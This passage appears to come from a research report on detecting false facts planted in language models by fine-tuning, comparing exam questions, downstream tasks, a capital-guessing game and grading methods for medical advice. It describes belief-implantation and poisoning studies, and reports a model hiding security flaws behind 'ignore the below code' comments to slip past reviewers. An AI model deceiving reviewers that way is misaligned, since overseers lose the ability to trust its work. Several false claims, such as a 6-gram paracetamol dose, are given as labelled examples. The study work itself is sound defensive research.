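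If the order is right, the trained model wrote the false claim much more often than it chose that claim from a list that included the truth. The difference is 30 points, with a standard error of about 9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes from one fact and one training run. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues compared the same two formats on a much larger set of planted facts and found similar results in both.

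The perfect scores for pretending are a serious problem for anyone who treats the measures as a definition of belief. The post also includes a reasonable objection to its own argument: adding hormones to a sample can fool a pregnancy test, but the test still works for people who use it normally. Likewise, a tester who asks a model straightforward questions, with no instruction to pretend, can usually take the answers at face value. According to the post, this holds for models in ordinary use, but researchers developing ways to plant beliefs may end up with a method that teaches the model to play along. Testers of commercial chatbots often can't see the system prompt, so they can't rule out an instruction to pretend.

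Slocum and colleagues tried to distinguish pretending from belief by telling the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. Models that were only pretending dropped the claim, while models trained on false documents mostly kept it. In the LessWrong post, pretending models kept the claim under similar pressure, with scores at or near 100%. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and almost the same instruction to pretend. Small differences in wording may decide which of the two conflicting instructions a model follows, so this check is less dependable than either result alone suggests.

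Questions where a false answer would hurt someone might provide a better test, because developers train models to avoid harm. A model that is only pretending to believe a claim should stop stating it in these cases. Slocum and colleagues found that, for moderately plausible false facts, pretending models stated the claim much less often than trained ones when a wrong answer would cause real harm. The LessWrong post tried a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions from imaginary users who planned to drink it. No version of the model endorsed the plan more than 20% of the time, and the pretending version endorsed it most often. As a commenter pointed out, the trained model had barely learned the claim, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

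### Planted facts in ordinary work

Slocum and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model would use a planted fact when nobody asked about it. They planted 24 facts, one at a time, and tested each in several settings. For example, a model taught the false baking temperature might have to advise on safety in commercial kitchens or estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, and a hotter oven should change both answers.

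The planted facts influenced a surprisingly wide range of tasks. One model had learned a false claim, backed by invented research, that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. Asked to improve a trading program, it built the effect into the code. When a university committee wanted advice on its finance courses, the model recommended psychology and neuroscience and cited the invented studies. In an estimate of tuition income, it even used those studies to explain the growth of graduate programs.

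Models also defended the planted false facts. One had learned that Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it. Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that made this claim, said the text came from a model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong. The model questioned a minor detail, whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, and repeated that the amendment had passed. It also maintained the claim through a four-turn debate with another model. Asking a different model to think for longer made little difference, and it rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

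The results depended heavily on how the false fact was planted. A false claim in the system prompt influenced the model's work, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Direct edits to the weights mostly had no effect on related tasks. Among models trained on documents, those trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the same way as those trained on many kinds of document, but they used the fact much less in indirect tasks. An exam can therefore miss large differences in how models use a false fact in their work.

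These experiments may make planted facts look easier to find in free text than they would be in practice. After training on thousands of documents about one subject, a model tends to bring it up unprompted. One model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced these unprompted mentions, but didn't eliminate them, by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each false document with a fixed marker. Misinformation scattered through a very large training set might appear only when a user raises the subject.

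Their percentages also exclude answers where the judge couldn't tell which version the model relied on. Suppose ten of a hundred replies about back pain name a maximum dose, and eight of those ten give the wrong one. The model's score would be 80% belief in the false dose, though only eight of the hundred users would have read it. The score measures what the model says when the subject comes up, while a harm rate also depends on how often the subject comes up.

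### Using the wrong law of gravity and rejecting it

In the clearest case of a model both using and rejecting a claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model applied the law in physics problems but called it false when asked for a critique. Gravity actually follows an inverse square law, so doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to a quarter, rather than to an eighth as it would under an inverse cube law.

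The request for a critique may have helped, since it implies that the text contains an error and the law of gravity is an obvious place to look. But the same kind of request didn't expose the false Kansas result. Wang and colleagues also found the split in Haiku without implying that either law was wrong. Haiku used the cube law in a physics problem but chose the square law when given descriptions of both and asked which was more likely to be true.

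Training probably added the false law without erasing the true one. Physics textbooks and web pages repeat the inverse square law constantly, and 40,000 false documents are few by comparison. A physics problem calls for a formula, and the recent training could make the model recall the false one first. A question about the law itself would lead the model to draw more on what it learned earlier. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the wider pattern: the false facts that models rejected on reflection were mostly ones that contradict basic knowledge.

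In another case, Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They then told the model to hide security flaws in its programs. It sometimes added such comments, apparently to hide the flaws, but it almost always called the claim false in the reasoned comparison. This is weaker evidence of a planted belief than the gravity case, because simply putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect.

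In both cases, asking a model to reflect can fail to reveal corruption. On the least plausible false facts, including the one about gravity, the trained models tended to choose the false option in plain multiple choice but the true one when asked to reason about both versions. An ordinary exam question might well have detected the false law of gravity, while the question that asked for reasoning would have missed it.

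### Guess the Capital

The experiments so far used a model to judge whether a task reflected the planted fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the judge with a fixed rule that turned a model's answers into a choice. They trained a model on 1,000 statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained a matched control on the true capitals. The model then played a guessing game that never appeared in its training.

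Each round uses eight city cards. For France, these include Paris, Berlin and six other capitals. The model answers seven questions, each of which names four of the cities and asks whether the capital of France is among them. It doesn't know that anyone will use the answers to make a choice. Since some models favor "true" or "false" whatever the question, the software also asks about the other four cities and combines the two results:

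score = ½ × [(log P(true) − log P(false)) for the four named cities − (log P(true) − log P(false)) for the other four]

A score of zero or more counts as a yes. The software then picks the card that best fits the seven answers, using the model's confidence to break ties.

The groups of four are chosen so that any two cities are in opposite groups on exactly four questions. One wrong answer therefore can't change the result. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model has to choose the group containing Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break also favors Berlin.

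Here are the results for five of the eight models, with the control's figure before the arrow and the false-trained model's after it:

| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions (%) | False capital chosen in the game (%) | Game accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
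| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

Across all eight, direct questions exposed the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but decisions favored the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than in the controls. The direct questions ranked two options by comparing the probabilities of the true and false capitals. A narrow test that lists both answers would therefore have found nearly every corrupted belief about these facts, while a tester who watched only the model's decisions could have missed most of them.

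The game's rule accounts for some of the gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest false-trained model favored the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with about 28% for models trained on the truth. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favor the false capital about 21% of the time for the false-trained model and 7% for the others. The actual game results are very close to these figures, though partly by luck, since the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. Even before the rule corrects any errors, 42.4% is far below the 100% on direct questions. The model had learned to complete a sentence about France's capital, and this carried over only partly to questions about groups of cities.

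The models trained by Slocum and colleagues used their planted facts much more readily than Tian and Rizoiu's did. This may be because Slocum and colleagues trained on many kinds of text, while Tian and Rizoiu used short statements of the capital. The finding that varied documents make a model use a fact more widely supports this explanation, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

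Counting only choices of the false capital also understates the damage. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the additional mistakes were other cities. This can happen when the model's answers are split between two capitals. Suppose it answers two of the separating questions as if the capital were Paris, the other two as if it were Berlin, and the remaining three correctly. The cards for Paris, Berlin and exactly one of the other six cities then each mismatch two answers. If the tie-break selects that third city, the mistake looks unrelated to the planted fact.

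### Facts that passed the direct question

When trained on half as many false statements, two small Qwen models each still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases, and so would have passed an exam on those facts. Those cases gave 375 game boards for each model. The smaller model chose the false capital where its control had chosen the true one on 26 boards (7%), and the larger model did so on 12 (3%). Two models that had both learned the true capitals differed in this way on only about 3 boards at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

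These changes are small, but they are good evidence that a planted fact can affect a model's decisions even when the model answers the right question correctly. In the larger model, 12 of the 18 switches to a false capital came from facts that had passed, so passing didn't show which decisions had changed. But the smaller model's narrowed margins would have given a tester some warning.

### After the correction

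Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair their models. Further training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help, and in one experiment the number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers. In the version of the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons.

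But their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Controls that had learned the true capitals from the start and then gone through the same correction scored 88.4%.

The models showed little sign of still believing the false capitals. They chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, or 3%, when random picks would have produced about 103. If they had still believed the false capitals, they should also have done well on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, because the right answer is the same whichever one a model believes. They got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls. Their raw answers carried almost no information, since they said "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct.

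This looks much more like a damaged skill than a lingering false belief. The models could complete a sentence about a capital but could no longer answer questions about groups of cities. The false training still contributed, because the controls went through the same correction and kept the skill. The false capitals also formed a cycle, with each affected country given the capital of another. Reversing so many swaps at once may have made the correction unusually destructive, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

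The result comes from three runs of one Qwen model and may not be typical. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, the corrected models still scored 82.7%. In Llama and Gemma, even the controls lost much of their ability to play after the correction, so we can't tell from those runs what the falsehoods contributed. Still, a developer who corrects a false dose in a model and then checks only that the model states the right one could miss serious damage to how the model uses the dose.

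### The story without the number

Capitals are easy to test because an answer is plainly right or wrong. Real misinformation often combines a number with a story, and a model may retain only one of them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, but that only 24 of them had been charged with lighting fires on purpose.

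Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. They then gave each trained model twelve prompts asking for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Ten of the prompts didn't mention arson. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after corrected posts and one after neutral text. The three false-post runs produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but each produced more than any control run.

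Only seven of the 15 answers gave the planted figure of 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. Searching the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts. An exam question about the number could miss them too, since a model that no longer reproduces 183 may reject it and still write that arsonists caused the fires.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, Tian and Rizoiu changed the number and the wording separately:

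| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | not reported here |
| 183 people, arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | not reported here |
| 183 people, charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models learned the claim about arrests from the wording of the passages, and the count from the number given in them. Models trained on passages that described charges never claimed there were arrests, whatever the number, while those trained on passages that described arrests did so even when the passages gave the correct count of 24. Models trained on the false wording also never gave the true account, that the 24 faced charges over deliberate fires, while those trained on the accurate wording gave it in at least half of their answers.

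Decisions based on the false number did not improve as the models forgot it. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models trained on the Facebook posts how many people faced charges for deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96. The models gave the exact false number less often, but their answers were still usually too high. Much of this error had causes other than the false posts, since models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong and those trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong.

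The same could happen with a drug dose. A model might no longer recall the false 6-gram dose it learned for paracetamol, but still tell people in severe pain that they can safely exceed the limit on the packet.

### False belief or a habit of bad advice

A pharmacist might recommend too much paracetamol out of ignorance, or might know the limit and ignore it because an employer wants to sell more tablets. The customer gets the same advice either way. Language models can have a similar split between a false belief about a fact and a trained disposition to give bad advice, and the two should respond differently to testing:

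| Test | False belief about one dose | Disposition to give bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice item on the dose | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Repeated requests for advice | The same wrong dose | Various bad recommendations |
| Someone else's text with the wrong dose | Accepts it | Flags it |
| Advice about other drugs | Normal | Often bad as well |

Real models can show signs of both a false belief and a disposition. The gravity model repeatedly used the same false law, as a false belief would predict, but then flagged that law in someone else's text, as a disposition would predict.

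Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned medical models on harmful recommendations, but it is unclear whether the models learned false beliefs or a disposition to give harmful advice. Their fairly steady exam scores are consistent with a disposition, but also with a few false beliefs about vaccines and drug combinations that the exams didn't cover. Multiple-choice questions about those same recommendations would help to distinguish the two explanations.

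Training can teach a model to state false claims without giving it a lasting belief in them. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the claims. Labelling the training documents as false had a much weaker effect, and the models still learned all but the least plausible claims, even though they could recognise the warning when asked about it. So whether a model comes to believe a false claim seems to depend more on whether the training text tells it to pretend than on whether the text is labelled false.

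A model may also act on a claim because it has learned that a model like itself would. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents which said that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. The model adopted harmless claims to a moderate extent and harmful ones much less. Ignorance can't explain why it adopted them, since the documents said they were false. The weaker adoption of harmful claims is reassuring for medicine, but this result comes from a single model.

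Dispositions can also spread beyond the subject a model was trained on. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on less related questions, but still behaved differently on a test of gender bias. A tester who suspects a habit of bad advice should therefore check related subjects as well as the training subject.

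In the paracetamol case, then, a model that picks 4 grams from a list but writes 6 grams in its advice may hold a false belief that the exam format hides, or it may know the correct dose and have learned to give bad advice. More documents stating the correct dose might fix a false belief, but they would teach little to a model that already knows the dose.

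## Grading free-text answers

To find out whether a model gives users the wrong dose of paracetamol, a tester has to read the advice it writes. The tester needs many replies, because most advice about back pain doesn't mention a maximum dose. The harder problem is reliably telling which claims in those replies are false.

### Running the test

The tester chooses topics, writes prompts about them and samples several replies to each prompt. The tester then splits the replies into claims and grades each claim against an outside reference, such as a handbook of drug doses. Since even a sound model makes some false claims, the tester also runs a matched control model through the same steps.

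A few prompts should ask about the suspect claim directly, which is often the quickest way to expose a planted fact, but most should leave the claim out. A direct question can draw the right answer from a model that relies on the wrong one elsewhere, as happened with the false law of gravity. If the prompt contains the false claim, a model may go along with it even if it doesn't rely on that claim elsewhere. It may explain why 6 grams is safe, just as two models went along with a question about how microchips got into vaccines. Only prompts that leave the claim out show how often an ordinary user would come across it.

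However, such prompts produce few relevant replies. If one reply in ten names a maximum dose, 500 replies contain only about 50 doses to check. The tester should report the false doses both as a share of the doses named and as a share of all replies.

Users' complaints are another source of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The test measures how often a new model makes any error in these conversations and how often it repeats the flagged one. The rate of repeated errors is closer to a test for corrupted beliefs, because a corrupted belief tends to produce the same mistake repeatedly. But the test can only include mistakes that users noticed, so it would probably miss an error such as a wrong dose, which few people with a bad back would notice.

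Several replies per prompt are necessary because a false claim may appear in only some of them. Replies to the same prompt resemble each other, though, so they provide less evidence than the same number of replies to different prompts. With m replies per prompt and a correlation r between them, a sample is worth about this many independent replies:

effective sample = total replies / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

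If r is 0.5, ten replies to each of 50 prompts are worth about 91 independent replies, while five replies to each of 100 prompts are worth about 167. The tester reads 500 replies either way, so writing more prompts is better.

When a tester splits a reply into claims, each claim has to keep the context needed to grade it. If the model writes, "Up to 6 grams a day is fine, and gentle walking will help more than bed rest," nobody can grade the first half without knowing the drug and the patient, so the tester has to rewrite it as "A healthy adult can safely take 6 grams of paracetamol a day." The tester also has to preserve denials. The reply "Some websites recommend 6 grams, which is dangerous" mentions the false dose without endorsing it, but a simple search for "6 grams" would count it as an error.

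### Matching answers against a reference

When a question has one short right answer, a tester can write it down and have a language model check whether each reply agrees with it, a method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. The model only has to recognise that "4,000 mg in 24 hours" means the same as "4 grams a day", which takes no medical knowledge. Measures that count shared words can't match answers reliably. They missed wrong drug names in the breast cancer study, and Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks* that such measures also tend to mark down right answers that use a synonym or an abbreviation.

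Chandak and colleagues measured how well different methods agree with the true grades using a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A Scott's π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when errors are rare. If 5% of replies are harmful, a grader that marks every reply harmless agrees with a perfect grader 95% of the time, but its π is about −0.03.

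They first tested the methods on hard mathematics questions, where a program can check the written answers. All the replies came from one 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Agreement with the true grades (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the right answer | 0.72 |
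| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Ranking the options by probability, without listing them | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer matters far more than the size of the grader. A tiny model given the reference answer graded much better than a huge one without it. The table also shows that averages can mislead. When the model accepted or rejected each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions it had got right.

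The last row is a reason for caution about option ranking, which in this experiment barely predicted whether the model would write the right answer to a given question. This is probably partly because models solve mathematics problems by writing out the steps, and scoring a bare answer skips them. The gap may well be smaller for a simple fact such as a dose.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two members of the team graded about 800 replies on each of two exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, by comparing them with the reference answers. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough and that had a single right answer, 493 from one exam and 126 from the other. On these, the larger recent matching models agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. The whole test cost no more than multiple choice, because models write shorter replies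 when they see no options.

Answer matching works less well for advice. The filtering removed many questions from law, psychology and history, and it would probably also have removed a question like "How should I manage my back pain?" because it has many acceptable answers.

The matching model could also miss a false claim added to a correct answer. Its instructions allow a reply to contain more than the reference answer and say that the model need not assess whether the reply is correct. A reply that gives the limit as "4 grams, or 6 if the pain is severe" could therefore count as a match for "4 grams". Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit these instructions by giving several answers at once. A tester who knows the suspect claim can guard against this problem by also matching each reply against the false answer.

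### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric lists things that a good reply should or shouldn't contain, each worth a number of points. Graders can use one to score a whole conversation that has no single right answer. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations came from language models and others from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users get bad advice.

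Each conversation ends with a user's question, which the model must answer. According to TechRound, a physician's criterion can add up to 10 points or subtract points for misleading advice; a grader based on GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the reply meets, and the result is a score between 0 and 1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists the five qualities the criteria cover as communication, instruction-following, accuracy, understanding of context and completeness, so accuracy is only one part of the score.

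Whether a rubric catches a false dose depends on its criteria. Suppose the rubric for a conversation about back pain gives 8 points for asking about warning signs such as numbness, 6 for suggesting gentle activity and 6 for recommending a doctor if the pain persists. A reply that does all of this gets 20 out of 20, even if it also recommends 6 grams of paracetamol. If the rubric also deducted 10 points for exceeding the maximum dose, the same reply would get 10 out of 20, or 0.5. The rubric has the same coverage problem as the exam, except that its author has to anticipate the error instead of the question.

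The average can hide a corrupted belief here too. Losing half the points on ten of the 5,000 conversations would lower the overall score by only 0.1 points out of 100, so a tester should look at the replies about the suspect topic separately.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, are a little higher than those of its predecessors on most versions of the test:

| Test (score out of 100, adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
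|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that several physicians validated) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, meaning flaws in the test leave the best models little room to improve their scores. It recommends the Professional version for comparing those models.

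Scores need adjusting for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI leaves the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged, lowers the scores of longer replies and raises those of shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, the penalty is 1.47 points per 500 extra characters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3,185 characters there, so its raw score of 68.2 fell to 64.7 (68.2 − 1.47 × 1,185/500).

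On the original HealthBench, adjusting for reply length changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 had a raw score of 58.4, against 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra, but it wrote longer replies and was 1.8 points behind after the adjustment. An older OpenAI chart gives GPT-5's thinking model 67.2 and doesn't mention an adjustment. That is higher than either raw score, probably because of longer replies or a different grading setup rather than better advice.

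Further training often changes how much a model writes, which makes it harder to detect corrupted beliefs by grading its answers. A model whose replies became much shorter, as the climate model's did, would lose rubric points for everything it left out, even if all its claims were true. A matched control that had learned the same short style would lose those points too, so comparing the two models would still be fair.

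A model with a good average score can also give some very poor replies. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case HealthBench performance was a third lower than their average, and that their weak points included emergencies and requests for missing information. The models it covers are now old, but the finding is still a good reason to record the worst score among several replies to each prompt as well as the mean.

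### Model judges

A model judge can grade a reply without a rubric or a reference answer. In Chandak and colleagues' version, the judge is given the question and the reply and uses its own knowledge to grade whether the reply is correct. This takes little work and can be used for almost any question, but the grade can only be as accurate as the judge's knowledge.

When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as judges, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers accepted as right, a dangerous kind of error because it lets false beliefs go undetected. Chandak and colleagues suggest that judges often accept a reply because it looks right. A corrupted model's reply usually does look right, since the false dose appears in fluent and otherwise sensible advice.

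The judge may also hold the same false belief as the model under test. Both probably learned from many of the same web pages, and a company that grades one of its models with another may have used some of the same training data for both. A second judge helps with random mistakes but not shared ones. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims independently, both miss only 4%. But if both learned from the same websites that 6 grams is safe, they will accept that claim every time.

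Warner and colleagues used two judges from different companies for most of the open-ended tests in their medical suite, pairing OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with a model from Google or xAI. Models ranked differently on these tests than on the ones software can grade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the software-graded tests but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, where two OpenAI models led. The OpenAI judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, but a Google judge graded some of the same replies and Gemini still did poorly. The two sets of tests also cover different tasks, so the choice of judges may explain little of the difference in rankings.

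Giving the judge a reference answer is the most effective remedy. DeepSeek V3 improved from 0.72 to 0.98 when given one. But the judge's own beliefs can still influence its grading. Warner and colleagues noticed that some new models know enough to correct a poor reference answer, which they describe as both a benefit and a problem. Such a judge could also overrule a good reference answer when its own belief is false.

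When harmful replies are rare, a judge can agree with physicians 95% of the time without catching a single one. The share of physician-identified harmful replies that the judge also flags is more useful than overall agreement. Testers can measure this directly by mixing replies with known false doses into the ordinary ones.

Automatic grading is still the only practical way to monitor a large service. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, and that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual issue fell by 71% in two months. A fall that large probably reflects real improvement. But a monitor that shares a false belief with the model would not have flagged that belief before or after the fall, so we can learn little from the figure about corrupted beliefs of that kind.

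### Screening with a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking medical text against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as *metoprolol – treats – high blood pressure*. The software extracts triples from a model's writing and flags any that aren't in the database. For example, the poisoned models wrote that metoprolol treats asthma. The software would flag this claim because a sound database doesn't contain *metoprolol – treats – asthma*.

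Unlike a model judge, a database lookup isn't affected by fluent writing, or by misinformation on the web unless someone adds it to the database. But a triple missing from the database isn't necessarily false. The database may be incomplete, or the software may have misread the sentence. If the software overlooks the "not" in "metoprolol does not treat asthma", it will flag a true statement. Simple triples also have no obvious place for a dose, so *Paracetamol – treats – pain* would pass at 4 grams or at 6 unless the database also stored maximum doses.

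Alber and colleagues report that their screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, a figure known as recall. They also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

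About four in five flags were therefore correct. But precision depends on how common harmful passages are in the test. If half the passages were harmful, 80% precision would mean that the screen also flagged about 23% of the safe ones. Harmful passages should be much rarer in real use, so most flags will be false alarms. The table assumes that the screen flags 20% of safe passages.

| Share of passages that are harmful | Harmful passages caught, per 1,000 | Safe passages flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
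|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 460 | 100 | 82% |
| 5% | 46 | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 9 | 198 | 4% |

At a harm rate of 5%, only about one in five flags from the same screen is right. For half of the flags to be right, the screen would have to flag fewer than 5% of safe passages. A hospital that blocked every flagged reply would mostly block good advice, and a clinician who had to check each one might soon stop paying attention.

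The screen is more useful for comparing two models than for picking out individual replies. Suppose 5% of a control's passages are harmful and 10% of a poisoned model's are, a difference about as large as the one in the vaccine experiment. The screen would flag 23.6% of the control's passages and 27.2% of the poisoned model's. To recover the true difference, the tester divides the difference in flags by the gap between the two flagging rates:

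difference in harm = difference in flags / (0.919 − 0.20) = 3.6 / 0.719 ≈ 5 points

False alarms make the difference harder to detect. With a perfect grader, a difference of this size would reach the usual 95% threshold with about 210 passages from each model. With the screen, it would take about 1,100, which is still little work for software. The correction assumes that the screen raises false alarms equally often for both models, which is more plausible when the control has had the same kind of training and writes in the same style.

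### Bad advice without a false claim to flag

Graders that check claims one by one can't detect what a reply leaves out. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department visits. Inaccuracies appeared in 10% of the summaries and invented content in 42%, but 47% left out something clinically relevant. In another study, GPT-4 found 80 clinically relevant drug interactions in patients' medication lists, while the standard method found 280. Newer models surely do better, but even a perfect check of those 80 interactions would not have revealed the missing ones.

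A corrupted belief can cause an omission. If a user mentions taking 5 grams of paracetamol a day, a model that has learned that 6 grams is safe may give good advice about exercise and never comment on the dose. No sentence in the reply is false, but without a warning the user could suffer serious liver damage. Graders can catch the omission by using a rubric that gives points for the warning, or by comparing the reply with those of a control model that usually includes it.

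A correct number can also appear in a false account. In the bushfire experiment, models still learned the false story about arson arrests from posts with the right count of 24, so a check for the number alone could have passed their answers. Similarly, a medical reply could correctly give the limit as 4 grams a day, then say that the body clears the drug by evening and the count can start again. Splitting the reply into claims helps here because the second claim is false by itself. It helps less when a reply wrongly connects two true claims, for example by implying that a patient recovered because of a drug they happened to take. Someone has to read the whole reply to notice that kind of error.

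References can also be wrong. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose and the tester's handbook still lists the old one, a model that knows the new limit will seem corrupted. References also differ between countries. Artsi and colleagues give the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that American laboratories report as a percentage and British ones in millimoles per mole. A result of 6.5% is the same as 48 mmol/mol, but a grader that compares only the numbers would mark them as contradictory. Similarly, "OD" on a prescription means "once daily" in Britain and "right eye" in North America. A control model loses marks for the same reasons, so these errors mostly cancel out when the two models' scores are compared, but they can badly distort the score of a single model.

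Finally, some claims can't be checked against any reference. When a model cites an invented study, as the one with false beliefs about financial markets did, the tester may find nothing that contradicts it. It is better to give such claims a separate label, because marking them all false would penalise true but obscure statements, and ignoring them would let invented evidence through. If a reference supports 60 of 100 claims, contradicts 5 and doesn't cover the other 35, the true error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. A tester who reports only the 5% is assuming that all 35 uncovered claims are true.

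## Review by clinicians

A clinician who reads a model's advice can judge what would happen to a patient who followed it. Advice to take 6 grams of paracetamol a day is risky for a healthy adult and far more so for someone with liver disease, while a wrong claim about who discovered the drug would hurt nobody. A grader that only counts false claims counts each as one error.

Clinicians can also notice what is missing. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians grade 888 chatbot answers. Their instructions give the example of advice about a child's fever that fails to mention that a feverish baby under three months old needs emergency care. Omissions may be more common than invented content. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians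 checked 12,999 sentences for errors in model-written medical notes. The rate of omissions was 3.45%, compared with 1.47% for invented content.

The third advantage is that clinicians can catch errors that nobody foresaw. Draelos and colleagues give another example, in which a chatbot recommends salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. Few rubric writers would think to deduct points for this advice. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench because it penalises only the unsafe advice that clinicians wrote down in advance.

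### Setting up a blind review

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a design worth copying in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency*. They asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, each question twice, and got 900 answers. An investigator who did no grading removed the models' names and any telltale formatting, gave each answer a random code and shuffled the order. Two respiratory physicians then graded every answer independently. They had practised on 70 answers to other questions, and the team had fixed the scoring rules before the real grading began.

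In a test for a corrupted belief, half of the answers that clinicians review should come from a matched control model. The same clinicians should read both models' answers to the same prompts, so that a strict reviewer is equally strict with both. Shuffling the two models' answers together helps because reviewers get tired and may change their standards after reading several dangerous answers in a row.

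Reviewers also need a written definition of harm, since almost any medical advice could hurt someone. Xiao and colleagues define a major safety error as one that could reasonably change what a patient does and raise the risk of serious harm. They grade safety from 0 to 3, separately from accuracy, because a model can describe a disease correctly and still tell the patient to wait in an emergency. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* instead uses a yes-or-no label, on the grounds that any unsafe answer is unacceptable and that grades add subjectivity. A yes-or-no label is reasonable for deciding whether to block an answer, but a comparison of two models should distinguish answers that could cause a mild rash from those that could cause liver failure.

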